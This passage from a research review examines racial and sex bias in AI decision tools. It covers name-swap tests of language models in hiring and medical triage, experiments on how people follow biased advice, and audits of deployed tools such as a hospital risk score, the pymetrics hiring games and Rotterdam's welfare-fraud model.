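Gao and colleagues suspect that the year of release explains the reversal. Developers first train a model on human writing, from which it may copy discrimination against minorities, and then adjust its behaviour. Early adjustments may have overcorrected, so that models favoured minorities, before later ones brought the difference close to zero. Lee and colleagues offer a similar explanation for their triage results. It is plausible, but neither team compared a model before and after these adjustments. Gao and colleagues' evidence for a change over time also relies on a single model from 2023.

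Other recent results don't fit a simple trend over time. *Linguistic Triggers of Gender and Racial Bias in Open-Weight LLMs* (Kitahara and Yamaguchi, 2026) tested six downloadable models, including Gemma 3 and Qwen 3, on job adverts with varied wording. Adverts that stressed assertiveness and ambition lowered women's scores, and those with coded hints about who would fit in greatly lowered non-white candidates' scores. Model size may also matter. Llama 3.1 8B had the widest racial gap in Gao and colleagues' test, while the much larger Llama 3.3 70B, released four months later, had no detectable gap.

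#### A realistic job

Tests on bare CVs can miss gaps that appear once a prompt looks more like a real employer's. Karvonen and Marks (2025), in *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability*, found almost no gap with simple prompts that included an instruction not to discriminate. They then added a company's name, its location and a description of its culture from its careers page. With Meta's details in the prompt, GPT-4o, Claude 4 Sonnet and Gemini 2.5 Flash recommended interviews for Black candidates 6 to 9 percentage points more often than for white candidates with the same CV. The gap in Mistral Small, an open model, grew from 2 points to 11.

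The effect was hard to predict. The gap disappeared when the leading models had to give their reasoning before answering, but it returned when the prompt also told them to accept only the top 10% of candidates. Deleting the passages about diversity from Meta's description made little difference, so the employer's stated values don't seem to be the cause. The instruction not to discriminate doesn't seem to explain the gap by itself either, since Gao and colleagues found smaller gaps in the same direction without it.

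The models' explanations did not help reveal the problem. Karvonen and Marks looked at 63 CVs on which Claude 4 Sonnet changed its decision when the candidate's race or sex changed, and its written reasoning never mentioned race or sex. Their prompts left out the detailed job descriptions that real recruiters would normally include. This omission could matter, because Kitahara and Yamaguchi got the opposite result by changing the advert.

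#### One at a time or side by side

Rozado (2026), in *Fairness in AI Decisions About People*, had 20 models choose between a man and a woman in situations such as promotions, mortgages and university admissions. Rozado submitted each pair of different files twice, swapping the sexes, so a stronger file helped each sex equally often. The models chose women 56.4% of the time. For unfavorable decisions, such as layoffs or evictions, they chose men 51.3% of the time, which is close to even. Differences by ethnicity were tiny or absent.

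Rozado also cites an earlier study in which models preferred women's CVs when choosing between a man and a woman but rated men and women about equally when given one CV at a time. The same model can produce both results. Suppose it scores a woman at 7.1 and a man with an identical CV at 7.0. If anyone above 6 gets an interview, both get one, but if the model has to choose between them, it picks the woman every time.

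When a model compares files side by side, their order also affects its choice. Across Rozado's favourable scenarios, the person listed first was chosen 57.2% of the time, so position mattered about as much as sex. This is a problem for a recruiter who pastes forty CVs into a chatbot in alphabetical order.

Vohra and Ravikiran ran a preregistered test in 2026 using applications for jobs, loans and medical triage that differed only in the name. Young and Matthews report that none of their 36 planned comparisons remained statistically significant after correction for multiple comparisons, and that switching between rating and ranking changed the results about as much as any change of name did.

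Some tasks also force models into decisions that nobody makes in practice. *AgentFairBench* (2026) asked AI agents whether to escalate an emergency patient. The clinician who checked its cases objected that triage sets an order of priority and doesn't turn people away. Experts agreed with the paper's answer key on 92% of the loan cases and 88% of the hiring cases, but only 67% of the triage cases.

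The evidence suggests that recent models, when asked for a plain yes or no about a CV, tend to treat the groups almost equally or slightly favour women and Black candidates. This may not hold for a different model, question or job advert, so each would need testing.

### What a name or label signals

A name can suggest a person's class, age, religion or first language as well as race. If employers reject applicants named Lakisha because they associate the name with poverty, the test has found discrimination, but it may not be based on race alone. AgentFairBench reports this difficulty with Hispanic names in particular.

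The best evidence on whether people respond to the race or the class a name suggests comes from a study of employers. *A Discrimination Report Card* (2023) analysed how often employers contacted applicants under 76 different first names. Race and sex explained nearly all the variation between names. Callback rates for names of the same race and sex were too similar to tell apart, whereas more middle-class names should have done better if employers were responding to class. Race is therefore the likelier explanation for employers' behaviour. This doesn't establish what a language model associates with a name, because models learn their associations from text.

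Other signals of identity can give different results. *Different Demographic Cues Yield Inconsistent Conclusions About LLM Personalization and Bias* (2026) compared cues for the same group, and Young and Matthews report that, across 14.8 million prompts, the cues had only partly overlapping effects on the models' answers. Models may be more careful when a person's race is stated outright than when a name suggests it. Karvonen and Marks removed names and mentioned alumni groups instead, and several models favoured candidates linked to Howard or Morehouse, two historically Black colleges, over those linked to Georgetown or Emory. This is weaker evidence about race because a college also signals prestige and networks, but it shows that hiding names from a model may not be enough to prevent bias.

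In medicine, identical treatment may be wrong. A doctor who sees severe abdominal pain in a 30-year-old woman has to consider an ectopic pregnancy, and a model that gave her the same advice it gave a man would be wrong. Lee and colleagues assumed that race and sex should never affect triage because the guidelines contain no rule based on either, though the researchers accept that both can be clinically useful. It is even harder to decide when homelessness should change the advice. It affects whether a patient can store insulin or return for a check-up, and a doctor might reasonably ask about mental health. But it is difficult to see why four in five patients labelled homeless should need mental-health screening when only one in eleven unlabelled patients with the same complaint does.

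A test that changes only a person's stated identity can show that the label changed the advice, but not which version of the advice was better. Telling a sensible adjustment from a stereotype requires an outside standard, such as a panel of doctors who judge each version of the case.

### What identical files leave out

A swap test gives good evidence that a signal caused a change in the output, which audits of real applicants rarely do. It does this by removing the differences between real people, so it can miss the many disparities that arise from those differences. For example, a tool that rejects every CV with an employment gap and recommends the rest would pass, because changing the name has no effect. But if 20 of 100 men and 40 of 100 women have taken time out of work, the tool recommends 80 men and 60 women, an impact ratio of 0.75.

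*Algorithmic Bias in Lending* (2025) found gaps of this sort in the prices of real loans from an online lender. Women paid higher interest than equally risky men, while Black borrowers paid less than equally risky borrowers of other races. Letting the model use race and sex could narrow these gaps, but American law forbids it. The corrected model would also score worse than the original on a swap test, because its answers would change with the applicant's sex.

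The test also doesn't capture differences between institutions. Two hospitals that serve different communities might use different models, one that gives the higher opioid dose 6% of the time and another that gives it 93% of the time. Their patients would then get very different care, even though each model could pass a swap test perfectly.

An average gap of zero can also hide changes that cancel out. In *Bias in the Tails*, Nghiem, Nguyen-Le and colleagues (2026) had four models write nearly a million summaries of CVs under different names. The facts in the summaries stayed much the same, but the praise and criticism shifted slightly with the name, mainly in the most extreme summaries. When another language model made hiring decisions from these summaries, the shifts made its decisions less stable without consistently favouring one group. If 50 candidates lose an interview when their names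 are changed and 50 others gain one, the average gap is zero. An auditor can tell this apart from ordinary randomness only by also rerunning the files with the names unchanged.

In many workplaces, a person would read those summaries and make the decision. Swapping names in a prompt can't show whether a recruiter would overlook a slightly warmer adjective or give it more weight than the model did.

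## Laboratory experiments with people who receive advice

Experimenters can answer such questions by giving people advice with a known bias and recording how they use it. The answers matter because employers and agencies often cite human review as their safeguard. Wilson, Sim and colleagues (2025) report in *No Thoughts Just AI* that only 21% of companies rejected applicants without human review in 2024.

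A reviewer can fail to correct a biased tool in several ways. She may simply follow its advice, which experimenters detect by comparing choices made with and without it. She may follow the advice more readily for one group than for another, which can create a disparity even if the tool treats both groups alike. Experimenters test for this by checking whether similar advice moves people further for one group. She may also learn the tool's bias and apply it without advice, so experimenters look at judgements people make before the advice appears or after it has gone.

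### Following a biased tool

Wilson and colleagues recruited Americans online to screen CVs for 16 jobs, half of them well paid, such as construction manager, and half poorly paid, such as housekeeper. They analysed 1,526 decisions by 528 people. Each screen showed CVs from five men, of whom two were white, two were Black, Asian or Hispanic, and one was clearly unqualified. Names and memberships of student and heritage societies signalled race. Participants had four minutes to pick three people to interview. Unless they picked the unqualified candidate, they had to choose both candidates from one pair and only one from the other.

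The researchers simulated the advice. Participants first screened candidates without advice, then with neutral, moderately biased and severely biased advice in random order. The severely biased advice recommended both candidates from one group and none from the other. The moderately biased advice favoured either white candidates or the other group, by about as much as three real language models had favoured white candidates when the researchers used them to rank CVs. The table shows how often people chose more white candidates than others, as estimated by the researchers' statistical model.

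| Advice | How often the tool favoured white candidates | People's choices, well-paid jobs | People's choices, poorly paid jobs |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 49% | 41% |
| Neutral | Evenly balanced | 49% | 54% |
| Moderate, towards white | About 75% | 75% | 70% |
| Moderate, away from white | About 25% | 25% | 23% |
| Severe, towards white | 100% | 90% | 85% |
| Severe, away from white | 0% | 9% | 14% |

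Without advice or with neutral advice, people didn't detectably favour either side. When the tool was moderately biased, their choices came very close to its own. Their choices were detectably less biased than the tool's only when its bias was severe, and then by just 9 to 15 percentage points. The moderate-bias results are less certain than they look in the table, since three of their eight comparisons with no advice or neutral advice could be due to chance.

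The design also gave people little reason to disagree with the tool. The researchers had chosen qualified CVs of similar quality, so the advice worked as a tie-breaker, and nobody could tell from a single screen that the tool was biased. People might have resisted more if it had recommended weak white candidates over strong Black ones. Some participants were probably not trying very hard. Wilson and colleagues excluded 15% of the original decisions because the participant had picked the unqualified candidate.

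Participants who said afterwards that the advice hadn't been important to them were still influenced by it in some cases. Their choices moved by an average of only 4 points when the severe tool matched common stereotypes, favouring white men for well-paid jobs and others for poorly paid ones, but by 49 points when it went against the stereotypes. Perhaps they recognised the familiar bias and missed the unfamiliar one, but this analysis was exploratory and the finding needs a new test.

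#### Taking a bias test first

Each participant also took an implicit association test, which uses sorting speed to measure how closely someone associates a racial group with high or low status. Some employers use such tests in bias training. Participants took the test before the CV screening in half of the conditions and after it in the other half.

People who screened CVs before taking the test favoured white candidates more for well-paid jobs than for poorly paid ones. Taking the test first shrank or reversed that difference. It raised the preference for Black and Hispanic candidates for well-paid jobs by about 13 points. For Asian candidates, the change came mainly from people choosing them about 13 points less often for poorly paid jobs. The overall pattern was statistically significant, but none of the individual comparisons was.

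Wilson and colleagues suggest that such tests could make people more resilient to biased AI, but they report no significant link between the test's effect and the kind of advice people saw. The test may therefore have made people less inclined to follow stereotypes in general, without making them better at resisting a tool's advice. People's scores on the test didn't help predict their choices.

#### Clinicians and explanations

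Trained professionals follow biased tools too. In *Measuring the Impact of AI in the Diagnosis of Hospitalized Patients*, Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues (2023) gave hospital doctors, nurse practitioners and physician assistants nine written cases of acute respiratory failure. For each case, the clinicians judged how likely pneumonia, heart failure or chronic obstructive pulmonary disease was to be the cause. They judged two cases without AI to set a baseline. According to HealthDay News (2023), standard AI models improved their accuracy and systematically biased ones reduced it.

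Regulators have suggested that explanations could protect users from a model's mistakes, so the researchers also tested this. The Hospitalist reports that they randomly assigned 226 clinicians to see explanations with the predictions and 231 to see predictions alone. The explanations were images that highlighted what the model had relied on, which for biased models could be plainly irrelevant, such as low bone density in patients over 80. The explanations still didn't help clinicians recover from what the University of Michigan's *Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations* calls a "serious decline in performance". If a model mistakes signs of old age for disease, clinicians who don't catch its errors will pass them on to older patients.

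Explanations may add little even when a model works well. *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful*, a 2026 review, describes an experiment in which 35 neurosurgeons read 25 brain scans. They were right 82.5% of the time on their own, 87.7% with the model's prediction, and 88.5% with both the prediction and an explanation. The 0.8-point gain from adding the explanation was small enough to be due to chance.

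### Following advice selectively

Selective following is harder to detect because the tool's output can pass every test. Green and Chen (2019), in *Disparate Interactions*, recruited 554 Americans online and asked each to estimate 25 real defendants' risk of missing court or being arrested again if released before trial. Participants saw each defendant's race, sex, age, charge and criminal record, and a randomly chosen group also saw a risk score. The score didn't use race, was well calibrated and was about as accurate as the ones American courts use.

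Because both groups judged the same defendants, Green and Chen could measure how far the score moved people:

influence = (average estimate with the score − average estimate without it) ÷ (score − average estimate without it)

A score's influence is how far it moves people's estimates toward it, as a fraction of the gap between their unaided estimates and the score. For example, if people estimate a 30% risk unaided, and people shown a score of 40% estimate 37%, the score's influence is 0.7. When the score was lower than people's unaided estimates, its influence was about 0.6 for both Black and white defendants. When it was higher, its influence was greater for Black defendants (0.68) than for white defendants (0.54).

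That is a 26% stronger influence in relative terms, but the difference in estimated risk is small. The higher scores raised estimates by 7.5 percentage points for Black defendants and 6.3 for white defendants, a difference of borderline statistical significance.

Green and Chen also found that people went above the score in 30% of predictions about Black defendants and 22% of those about white defendants, and below it in 29% and 37%, respectively. Race had no detectable effect on these departures once the researchers accounted for other facts in the profiles, such as earlier arrests, convictions and missed hearings. Black defendants had more of these on average. The score already reflected the defendant's record, so people who went above it because of a long record were counting that record twice.

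The score still made people's judgements more accurate for both Black and white defendants. It cut their overall false positive rate from 17.7% to 14.8%, compared with 10.1% for the score alone. For each race, people with the score closed about 39% of the gap between the unaided rate and the score's own rate. Following the score selectively therefore did not cancel its benefit here, but people with the score still had a false positive rate of 18.3% for Black defendants and 9.0% for white defendants.

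Participants were poor judges of when to trust the tool. Their ratings of its accuracy and fairness had no detectable relation to how it had performed on the defendants they saw, and the more confident they were in their own predictions, the worse they did. In *Algorithmic Risk Assessments Can Alter Human Decision-Making Processes in High-Stakes Government Contexts*, Green and Chen (2020) also worry that a score makes people care more about reducing risk and less about other aims, so a judge with a better estimate of risk might still make a worse decision.

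#### Skin disease on light and dark skin

Groh, Badri and colleagues (2024), in *Deep learning-aided decision support for diagnosis of skin disease across skin tones*, tested 389 dermatologists and 459 primary-care doctors from 39 countries on photographs of 46 skin diseases. Doctors could list up to three diagnoses. Without help, dermatologists listed the right diagnosis 38% of the time and primary-care doctors did so 19% of the time. Both groups were about 4 percentage points less accurate on dark skin.

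The doctors then saw a suggestion from a model that was about equally accurate on all skin tones. One version was right 47% of the time. To imitate a better future system, the researchers corrected many of that version's mistakes, creating a second that was right 84% of the time. The suggestions raised the accuracy of both kinds of doctor by more than a third, but they widened the accuracy gap between light and dark skin among the primary-care doctors.

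A hypothetical example shows why that is surprising. Suppose a doctor correctly diagnoses 200 of 1,000 patients with light skin and 150 of 1,000 with dark skin, and a tool suggests the right answer for half of the patients she misdiagnoses. If she accepts 60% of those correct suggestions in both groups, she ends up with 440 and 405 correct diagnoses. The gap narrows from 50 patients to 35 because the tool has more of her errors to correct among patients with dark skin. But the gap roughly doubles, to 99, if she accepts only 45% of the correct suggestions for patients with dark skin, since she then diagnoses only 341 of them correctly.

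Unequal acceptance is therefore a likely explanation for the wider gap, since doctors may struggle to recognise a correct suggestion on skin tones they rarely see. Primary-care doctors with mostly or only white patients were 7 points less accurate on dark skin before they had any help. Research on this difference in accuracy is fairly limited. Ding, Chin and colleagues (2026), in *Diagnostic accuracy in dermatology across skin tones*, searched for studies comparing doctors' or medical students' accuracy on light skin and skin of colour, and included only 16.

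### How a group-blind score can leave prejudice in place

*On the Fairness of Machine-Assisted Human Decisions* (Gillis, McLaughlin and Spiess, 2021) gives a mathematical reason why a tool that is fair by itself may improve fairness less once a person uses it. In the paper's model, the decision-maker wants to be accurate but overestimates the difference between two groups. If the tool ignores group membership, its output contains no information about that difference, so she has no reason to revise her estimate.

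Suppose a manager believes that male job applicants would average 70 on a skills test and similar female applicants 50. The real averages are 66 and 62. The manager gives equal weight to her own beliefs and to a tool's prediction, which is either one average for all applicants or a separate average for each sex.

| Advice | Tool alone (men, women) | Manager with the tool (men, women) | Manager's gap |
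|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 70, 50 | 20 |
| Pooled average | 64, 64 | 72, 52 | 20 |
| Separate averages | 66, 62 | 68, 56 | 12 |

The manager learns from the pooled prediction of 64 that applicants are better than she thought, so she raises both estimates by 2 points. But she knows that the prediction mixes men and women, so she still adjusts it up for men and down for women. Separate averages give her evidence against her belief about how men and women differ. If the tool decided alone, the pooled prediction would be more equal, with a gap of 0 instead of 4. When the manager decides, the separate averages lead to a smaller gap and also make her more accurate about both sexes.

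In the simplest version of the model, where the training data contain equal numbers from each group, the gap with separate averages is:

manager's gap = w × believed gap + (1 − w) × true gap, where w = σ² ÷ (σ² + nτ²/2)

Here n is the number of past cases, σ² is how much individual results vary within a group, and τ² is how unsure the manager is of her beliefs. In the example, w is one half. If the tool has more data or the manager is less sure of her beliefs, w is smaller and she ends up closer to the truth. With the pooled average, her gap stays at 20 however much data the tool has.

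The result depends on the manager having a false belief and being willing to revise it. A dogmatic manager won't revise hers, and one who simply prefers hiring men has no false belief to correct. The averages also have to be accurate, because separate figures based on biased records could confirm her prejudice.

Gillis and colleagues asked 1,241 people recruited online to guess how well others had done on a maths test. Participants saw each test-taker's age, sex and education, plus the average score of similar people. This average was calculated either for both sexes together or for each sex separately. Women in this sample had done better than men, but participants who saw the combined averages guessed that men had done better. Those who saw separate averages rated the sexes about equally.

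That matches the model's prediction, but apparently for a different reason. When the researchers compared men and women of similar age and education, participants given pooled averages rated them about equally. Participants seem to have misjudged how education relates to test scores for each sex, rather than marking women down directly. In the same comparison, separate averages made guesses more accurate but widened the difference between the sexes, because participants rated women higher. The researchers call these results preliminary.

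### Learning the tool's bias

So far the bias lasts only while the reviewer uses the tool. In *How human–AI feedback loops alter human perceptual, emotional and social judgements*, Glickman and Sharot (2024) tested whether people also adopt the bias themselves. Their first task did not involve social groups. Participants saw sets of 12 faces, each set for half a second, and judged whether the average expression was more sad or more happy. Half of the sets were more sad, but participants classified 53% of all sets that way.

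A neural network trained on those answers classified 65% of the sets as sad. It amplified the bias because the answers were noisy. When Glickman and Sharot trained the network on correct answers with a 3-point bias towards "sad", the bias stayed at 3 points. When they trained it on random answers with the same bias, it classified every set as sad, because always giving the more common answer was the most accurate option available.

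New participants then worked alongside the 65% network. They answered first, then saw the network's answer and could change their own. Their first answers, given before they saw any advice on those faces, started out unbiased, at 50% sad, and reached 61% by the last of six rounds. People who saw other humans' answers instead showed no such drift.

Participants' beliefs about the source of the advice also affected how often they changed their answers. They did so in 33% of disagreements with the network but only 11% of disagreements with a person. When the researchers presented human answers as a machine's, participants changed their answers in 32% of disagreements.

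An experiment more directly about social inequality used Stable Diffusion, a popular image generator. When asked for pictures of a financial manager, it produced white men 85% of the time. Participants saw six photographs, of a man and a woman from each of three racial groups, and picked the person most likely to be a financial manager. They chose the white man 32% of the time before looking at the generated pictures and 38% afterwards. Among people who looked at abstract patterns instead, the share fell from 28% to 27%.

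This is the only one of these tests in which people made their judgements after the biased material was gone, and they made them straight away. Glickman and Sharot say research is still needed on how long the effect lasts. If it does last, a reviewer would remain biased for some time after a biased tool was switched off, and her later decisions could carry the bias into the next tool's training data.

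People can also learn good habits from a tool. When people judged the direction of moving dots, an accurate algorithm reduced the average error in their own estimates from 15.0 to 13.5 points. An algorithm that overestimated by 25 points shifted their estimates by about 2 points, and by 5 in a longer follow-up. The two algorithms' measured influence was equal, but participants thought the accurate one had influenced them more.

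### From the laboratory to the workplace

Most of these participants were members of the public doing short online tasks for small payments. Participants in Green and Chen's study earned $3.54 on average, and their answers did not affect whether anyone went to jail. A recruiter or judge has more training and more to lose from a mistake, but may also have more cases waiting and less time for each. In Wilson and colleagues' data, hiring experience had no detectable effect on people's choices, though few laboratory volunteers screen CVs for a living. The medical studies recruited professionals, but had them judge photographs and written cases instead of seeing patients in person.

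Some of the simulated tools were also more biased than real ones are likely to be. An employer would probably notice a tool that never recommended a Black candidate for a well-paid job. Even the moderate bias in the CV experiment, which came from CV-ranking models, looks much larger than the gaps that Gao and colleagues found in newer chat models, though the two measures aren't directly comparable. People who copy a nearly neutral tool should make nearly neutral choices, as participants did when the advice was neutral.

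Laboratory tasks probably exaggerate how closely people follow a tool, because they leave out much of the information that real decision-makers have. A participant given a five-line profile has little else to weigh against a score, while a judge may have seen the defendant show remorse. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi conclude that risk scores have had at most modest effects on bail and sentencing decisions in real courts, where judges often override them. But a judge who overrides lenient scores mainly when the defendant is Black would follow the tool less than these volunteers did and still add a racial disparity of his own.

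## Audits of tools in use

Audits of deployed tools use the scores that real patients, job applicants and welfare recipients received, so they can measure how large a disparity is in practice. Volunteers in an experiment, by contrast, know that nobody will lose a job or a benefit because of their answers. But auditors can only use the records that the tool's owner kept and agreed to share, and those records rarely show what happened to people at the end of the process.

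### A health score that predicted spending

American health systems offer extra nursing and appointments to patients with complex needs. Places are expensive, so the health systems use software to decide who should get one. In *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm used to manage the health of populations*, Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues (2019) audited one widely used score at a large academic hospital, using records from 2013 to 2015 for 6,079 Black and 43,539 white patients. The hospital automatically put forward patients in the top 3% of scores and asked doctors to consider anyone else above the 55th percentile.

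The score was designed to predict the next year's medical spending without using race, and its predictions were close to calibrated. Among patients in the top 5% of scores, spending averaged $35,541 for Black patients and $34,059 for white patients, so the tool would have passed an audit that checked only spending.

The result was very different for illness. At the automatic threshold, Black patients averaged 4.8 active chronic conditions and white patients 3.8. Black patients also had more severe high blood pressure, diabetes, kidney failure and anaemia than white patients with the same score. As in the earlier hospital example, the reason is that the tool ranks patients by predicted spending, and Black patients cost $1,801 a year less than white patients with the same number of conditions. Black patients had less surgery and specialist care, and more emergency visits and dialysis.

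The gap in illness could be wider than these figures show. A condition enters the records only once someone has diagnosed it, and Black patients had fewer outpatient visits, at 4.3 a year compared with 4.9.

#### Changing the target

In a simulation, Obermeyer and colleagues replaced healthier white patients above the programme's threshold with sicker Black patients below it, until the patients at the margin were equally ill. This raised the Black share of patients automatically put forward for the programme from 17.7% to 46.5%. The second figure is the study's best known, but no real tool could be expected to reach it, because the simulation used patients' actual health in the year the score was meant to predict.

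A more realistic test was to train new models on the same kind of inputs, again without race, changing only the target. The table describes the 3% of patients each model scored highest.

| Target | Black share of the group | Group's share of all spending | Group's share of all active chronic conditions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total spending | 14.1% | 16.5% | 10.5% |
| Avoidable spending (emergencies and hospital stays) | 21.0% | 14.2% | 13.0% |
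| Active chronic conditions | 26.7% | 12.1% | 14.8% |

Predicting illness instead of spending nearly doubled the share of Black patients among those selected. It also made the model worse at finding expensive patients, which matters if the programme exists to save money. Obermeyer and colleagues respond that such programmes mainly prevent medical crises and raise some kinds of spending, such as primary care. They and the health systems assume that the sickest patients benefit most from a place in the programme, but the audit didn't test this.

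#### What the doctors did

Doctors could override the score by suggesting patients well below the automatic threshold. Of the patients who enrolled, 19.2% were Black, compared with the 18.3% expected if the hospital had picked at random among people with similar scores. Obermeyer and colleagues credit doctors with undoing a small part of the bias, but by their own statistical test the difference could easily be due to chance.

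Choosing the patients with the most predicted illness within each band of scores would have raised the Black share much further, to 26.9%. This is close to the 29.2% expected from ignoring the score and ranking everyone by predicted illness. Human review therefore left most of the disparity in place, much as the laboratory experiments would suggest.

#### The maker's response and later research

The researchers then contacted the company that made the algorithm. The company repeated the analysis on its own national data, covering about 3.7 million patients, and found the same problem, so the result wasn't limited to one hospital. At equal scores, Black patients had 48,772 more active chronic conditions in total than white patients. A trial version that predicted a mix of health and spending cut this excess by 84%, to 7,758. As of 2019, such a version was planned for the product but had not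 yet been added.

*Risk scores, label bias, and everything but the kitchen sink* (Zanger-Tishler, Nyarko and Goel, 2024) proves that adding an input can make a model worse at predicting the outcome of interest if the model is trained on a proxy for that outcome. Developers often include every input they have because they assume extra information can't hurt. Suppose two patients had the same medical spending last year, but one of them lives an hour from the nearest clinic. She probably skipped some care because of the journey, so she is likely to be sicker than the other patient. She will also probably spend less next year, for the same reason. A model that uses distance as an input will give her a lower score, which predicts her spending more accurately but her illness less accurately.

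The general rule is to leave out an input if, with the other inputs held fixed, it is linked in opposite directions to the stand-in target and the real outcome. Applying this rule takes some judgement, because developers usually use a stand-in when they can't observe the real outcome.

*Detecting, Characterizing, and Mitigating Implicit and Explicit Racial Biases in Health Care* presents AEquity, a method for spotting a bad target early. The test used health-insurance claims and the three kinds of target in the table above. AEquity could identify the least biased target from 1,024 patients' records, 3% of those available. A hospital could in principle run a check of that size before using a tool.

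Hospitals may lack staff who know to ask for an audit. Tzortzatou Nanopoulou discusses the spending-based score alongside a widely used sepsis model that performed poorly at its standard alert thresholds. She hypothesizes that these problems arose because the people running such systems often didn't know how to judge whether they worked.

### Job applicants screened by one vendor

The hiring software that Bommasani and colleagues studied, made by the company pymetrics, has job applicants play short online games that measure traits such as risk-taking, processing speed and altruism. For each client, pymetrics trains a model to distinguish the game results of at least 50 current employees in the role from those of random people in its database. The model therefore measures how closely applicants resemble the client's current employees, not how well they would perform in the job. It gives each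 applicant a score between 0 and 1 and recommends those above 0.5.

The data cover 4,197,168 applications by 3,372,132 people to 1,746 positions at 156 employers, from December 2018 to December 2022. Pooled selection rates meet the four-fifths rule. The next table gives the results by position. A position counts as showing adverse impact if the impact ratio is below 0.8 and the gap remains statistically significant after correction for multiple testing.

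| Group | Positions tested | Positions with adverse impact | Share of the group's applications sent to them | Share of the group's applicants who applied to at least one |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Black | 772 | 82 (10.6%) | 25.9% | 30.7% |
| Asian | 883 | 47 (5.3%) | 14.7% | 18.5% |
| Hispanic | 748 | 6 (0.8%) | 1.6% | 2.0% |
| White | 877 | 4 (0.5%) | 0.8% | 1.1% |

The researchers' press summary, Stanford HAI's *AI Hiring Tools Can Yield Racial Bias and Systemic Rejection* (2026), reports that 26% of Black applicants were affected. In the paper, 26% is the share of applications, and the share of applicants is higher. If Black and Asian applicants had been recommended for these positions as often as the most-recommended group, another 11,513 applications from Black applicants and 29,320 from Asian applicants would have advanced.

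Adverse impact fell far more often on Black applicants, in 82 positions, than on white applicants, in four. The gap between men and women was much smaller, with adverse impact on women in 17 positions and on men in one. Among groups defined by both race and sex, Black women were the most exposed. About half of them applied to at least one position that showed adverse impact on Black women relative to the most-recommended group.

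Pymetrics tries to remove such gaps before it releases a model. In a study that the company paid for, outside researchers inspected seven of its models and confirmed that it had constrained them during training to avoid adverse impact. The later gaps may have arisen because job applicants differ from the people on whom the company tested the model. If so, testing a model before release can't replace testing it on real applicants.

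For comparison, Bommasani and colleagues mention that Kline, Rose and Walters found discrimination against Black-sounding names in 7% of positions in the experiment with fictitious applications described earlier. The two percentages measure different things, because the fictitious applicants were alike on average apart from traits such as the name, whereas the real applicants played the games differently. Nobody outside the company knows whether those differences were related to the work. Adverse impact alone doesn't make a practice illegal under American law.

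#### Rejected everywhere

Many firms buy screening software from the same few vendors. Someone whom one firm's software rejects might then fare badly with the others too, which is also an issue in *Mobley v. Workday*, an American lawsuit over another vendor's tools. Bommasani and colleagues tested for this by comparing how often people failed at every position they applied to with how often that would happen if the positions decided independently:

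expected share rejected everywhere = (1 − s₁) × (1 − s₂) × … × (1 − sₖ)

Here s₁ to sₖ are the selection rates of the k positions. Suppose three positions have rejection rates of 30%, 40% and 50%. If the decisions are independent, 6% of people who apply to all three will be rejected for all three (0.3 × 0.4 × 0.5). If instead the three models rank everyone in the same order, anyone rejected for the position with the lowest rejection rate is also rejected for the other two, so the share is 30%.

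The pymetrics data lie between those extremes. Of the people who applied to four positions, 10% were not recommended for any of them. The average rejection rate across positions was 41.8%, so if the decisions had been independent, roughly 3% would have been rejected from all four. The exact baseline depends on which positions those people chose. Of the people who applied to ten positions, 4% were rejected from all ten. The paper's abstract reports this figure, but it is based on only 522 people, about 21 of whom were rejected everywhere. Across the whole dataset, the excess over the baseline was statistically clear.

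This is partly because Pymetrics reuses a person's game results for 330 days, so a bad session can count against them for most of a year. It also used each of 42 models for positions at more than one company. Someone who applied to two positions that shared a model would get the same score twice, but very few people did.

Another possible reason is that some applicants are so weak that any competent recruiter would turn them down. They would fail everywhere even if no two employers shared a vendor. Bommasani and colleagues can't rule this out because they have no independent measure of applicants' ability.

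Bommasani and colleagues compared their pymetrics results with data from Kline, Rose and Walters, treating fictitious applications with the same name and personal traits as one person. In the Kline data, the share of applicants rejected everywhere matched what would be expected if employers' decisions were independent. Bommasani and colleagues suggest that the higher-than-expected share at pymetrics may therefore come from employers using a single vendor. The comparison is weaker than it looks because Kline's team designed the applications to be equally appealing. With no strong or weak candidates, rejections would look close to independent whatever software the employers used. The jobs also differed, since those in the Kline study were all entry-level and American, while pymetrics recruits worldwide and for posts up to director.

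Because the models always give the same answer to the same game results, the researchers could also simulate what would have happened if people had applied more widely. They had pymetrics score 939 applicants from a random sample with 495 models. Even the least successful applicant got recommendations from 52 models. Simulated applicants who kept to positions that attracted similar people needed 25 applications to bring their chance of failing everywhere below 0.1%. They would have needed ten if the models' decisions had been independent. A recommendation only gets an applicant considered by a recruiter, so getting a job would take more applications.

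#### Does a shared vendor shut people out?

Hedden and Raghavan (2026), in *Algorithmic Monoculture and its Critics*, doubt that shared algorithms leave more people without work. If the number of jobs is fixed, so is the number of people who don't get one. Suppose three people apply to two firms that hire one person each, in turn. If the firms share a ranking, the first hires the top candidate, the second hires the runner-up, and the third candidate gets no job. If each firm has its own ranking, one person still gets no job. When every possible ranking is equally likely, each candidate has a one in three chance of getting no job in both cases.

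Hedden and Raghavan make a similar point about groups. If every available algorithm ranks some group at the bottom, sharing one algorithm guarantees that a group will do badly, while using several gives its members other chances. If no algorithm is that biased, a single shared one can't exclude a whole group, but several different ones together still can by chance. They add that discrimination may be easier to find and correct when everyone uses the same algorithm.

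Hedden and Raghavan's argument is about who ends up with a job, while the pymetrics data show only who gets past the first screen. The number of people who can pass that screen isn't fixed, so using different algorithms can let more people through. The dispute is therefore partly about whether applicants benefit from being considered by a recruiter and then turned down. Hedden and Raghavan think they usually don't, apart from getting some encouragement or interview practice.

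The three-person example also covers only one round of hiring. Someone whose low game results stay the same for 330 days may be rejected in several rounds in a row. Bommasani and colleagues cite research linking long unemployment to worse health and poorer job prospects. Even if total unemployment stays the same, particular people may be unemployed for longer. The audit can't show whether this happened, because it doesn't include data on who was eventually hired.

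Hedden and Raghavan accept one objection to shared algorithms. Several different algorithms can together draw on more information about candidates than a single one of the same quality, and they make firms more likely to try unfamiliar kinds of candidates. Combining them into one shared algorithm could recover much of this benefit, but it is unclear whether firms could do this in practice.

### Welfare recipients flagged as fraud risks

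From 2017 to 2021, Rotterdam used a machine-learning model to score its roughly 30,000 welfare recipients. According to Lighthouse Reports' *Methodology*, the consultancy Accenture helped build the model. Its 315 inputs included age, sex, language skills, the length of a person's relationships and caseworkers' remarks on appearance. The city ranked all recipients by score and investigated about 1,000 of the highest-scoring people in an average year.

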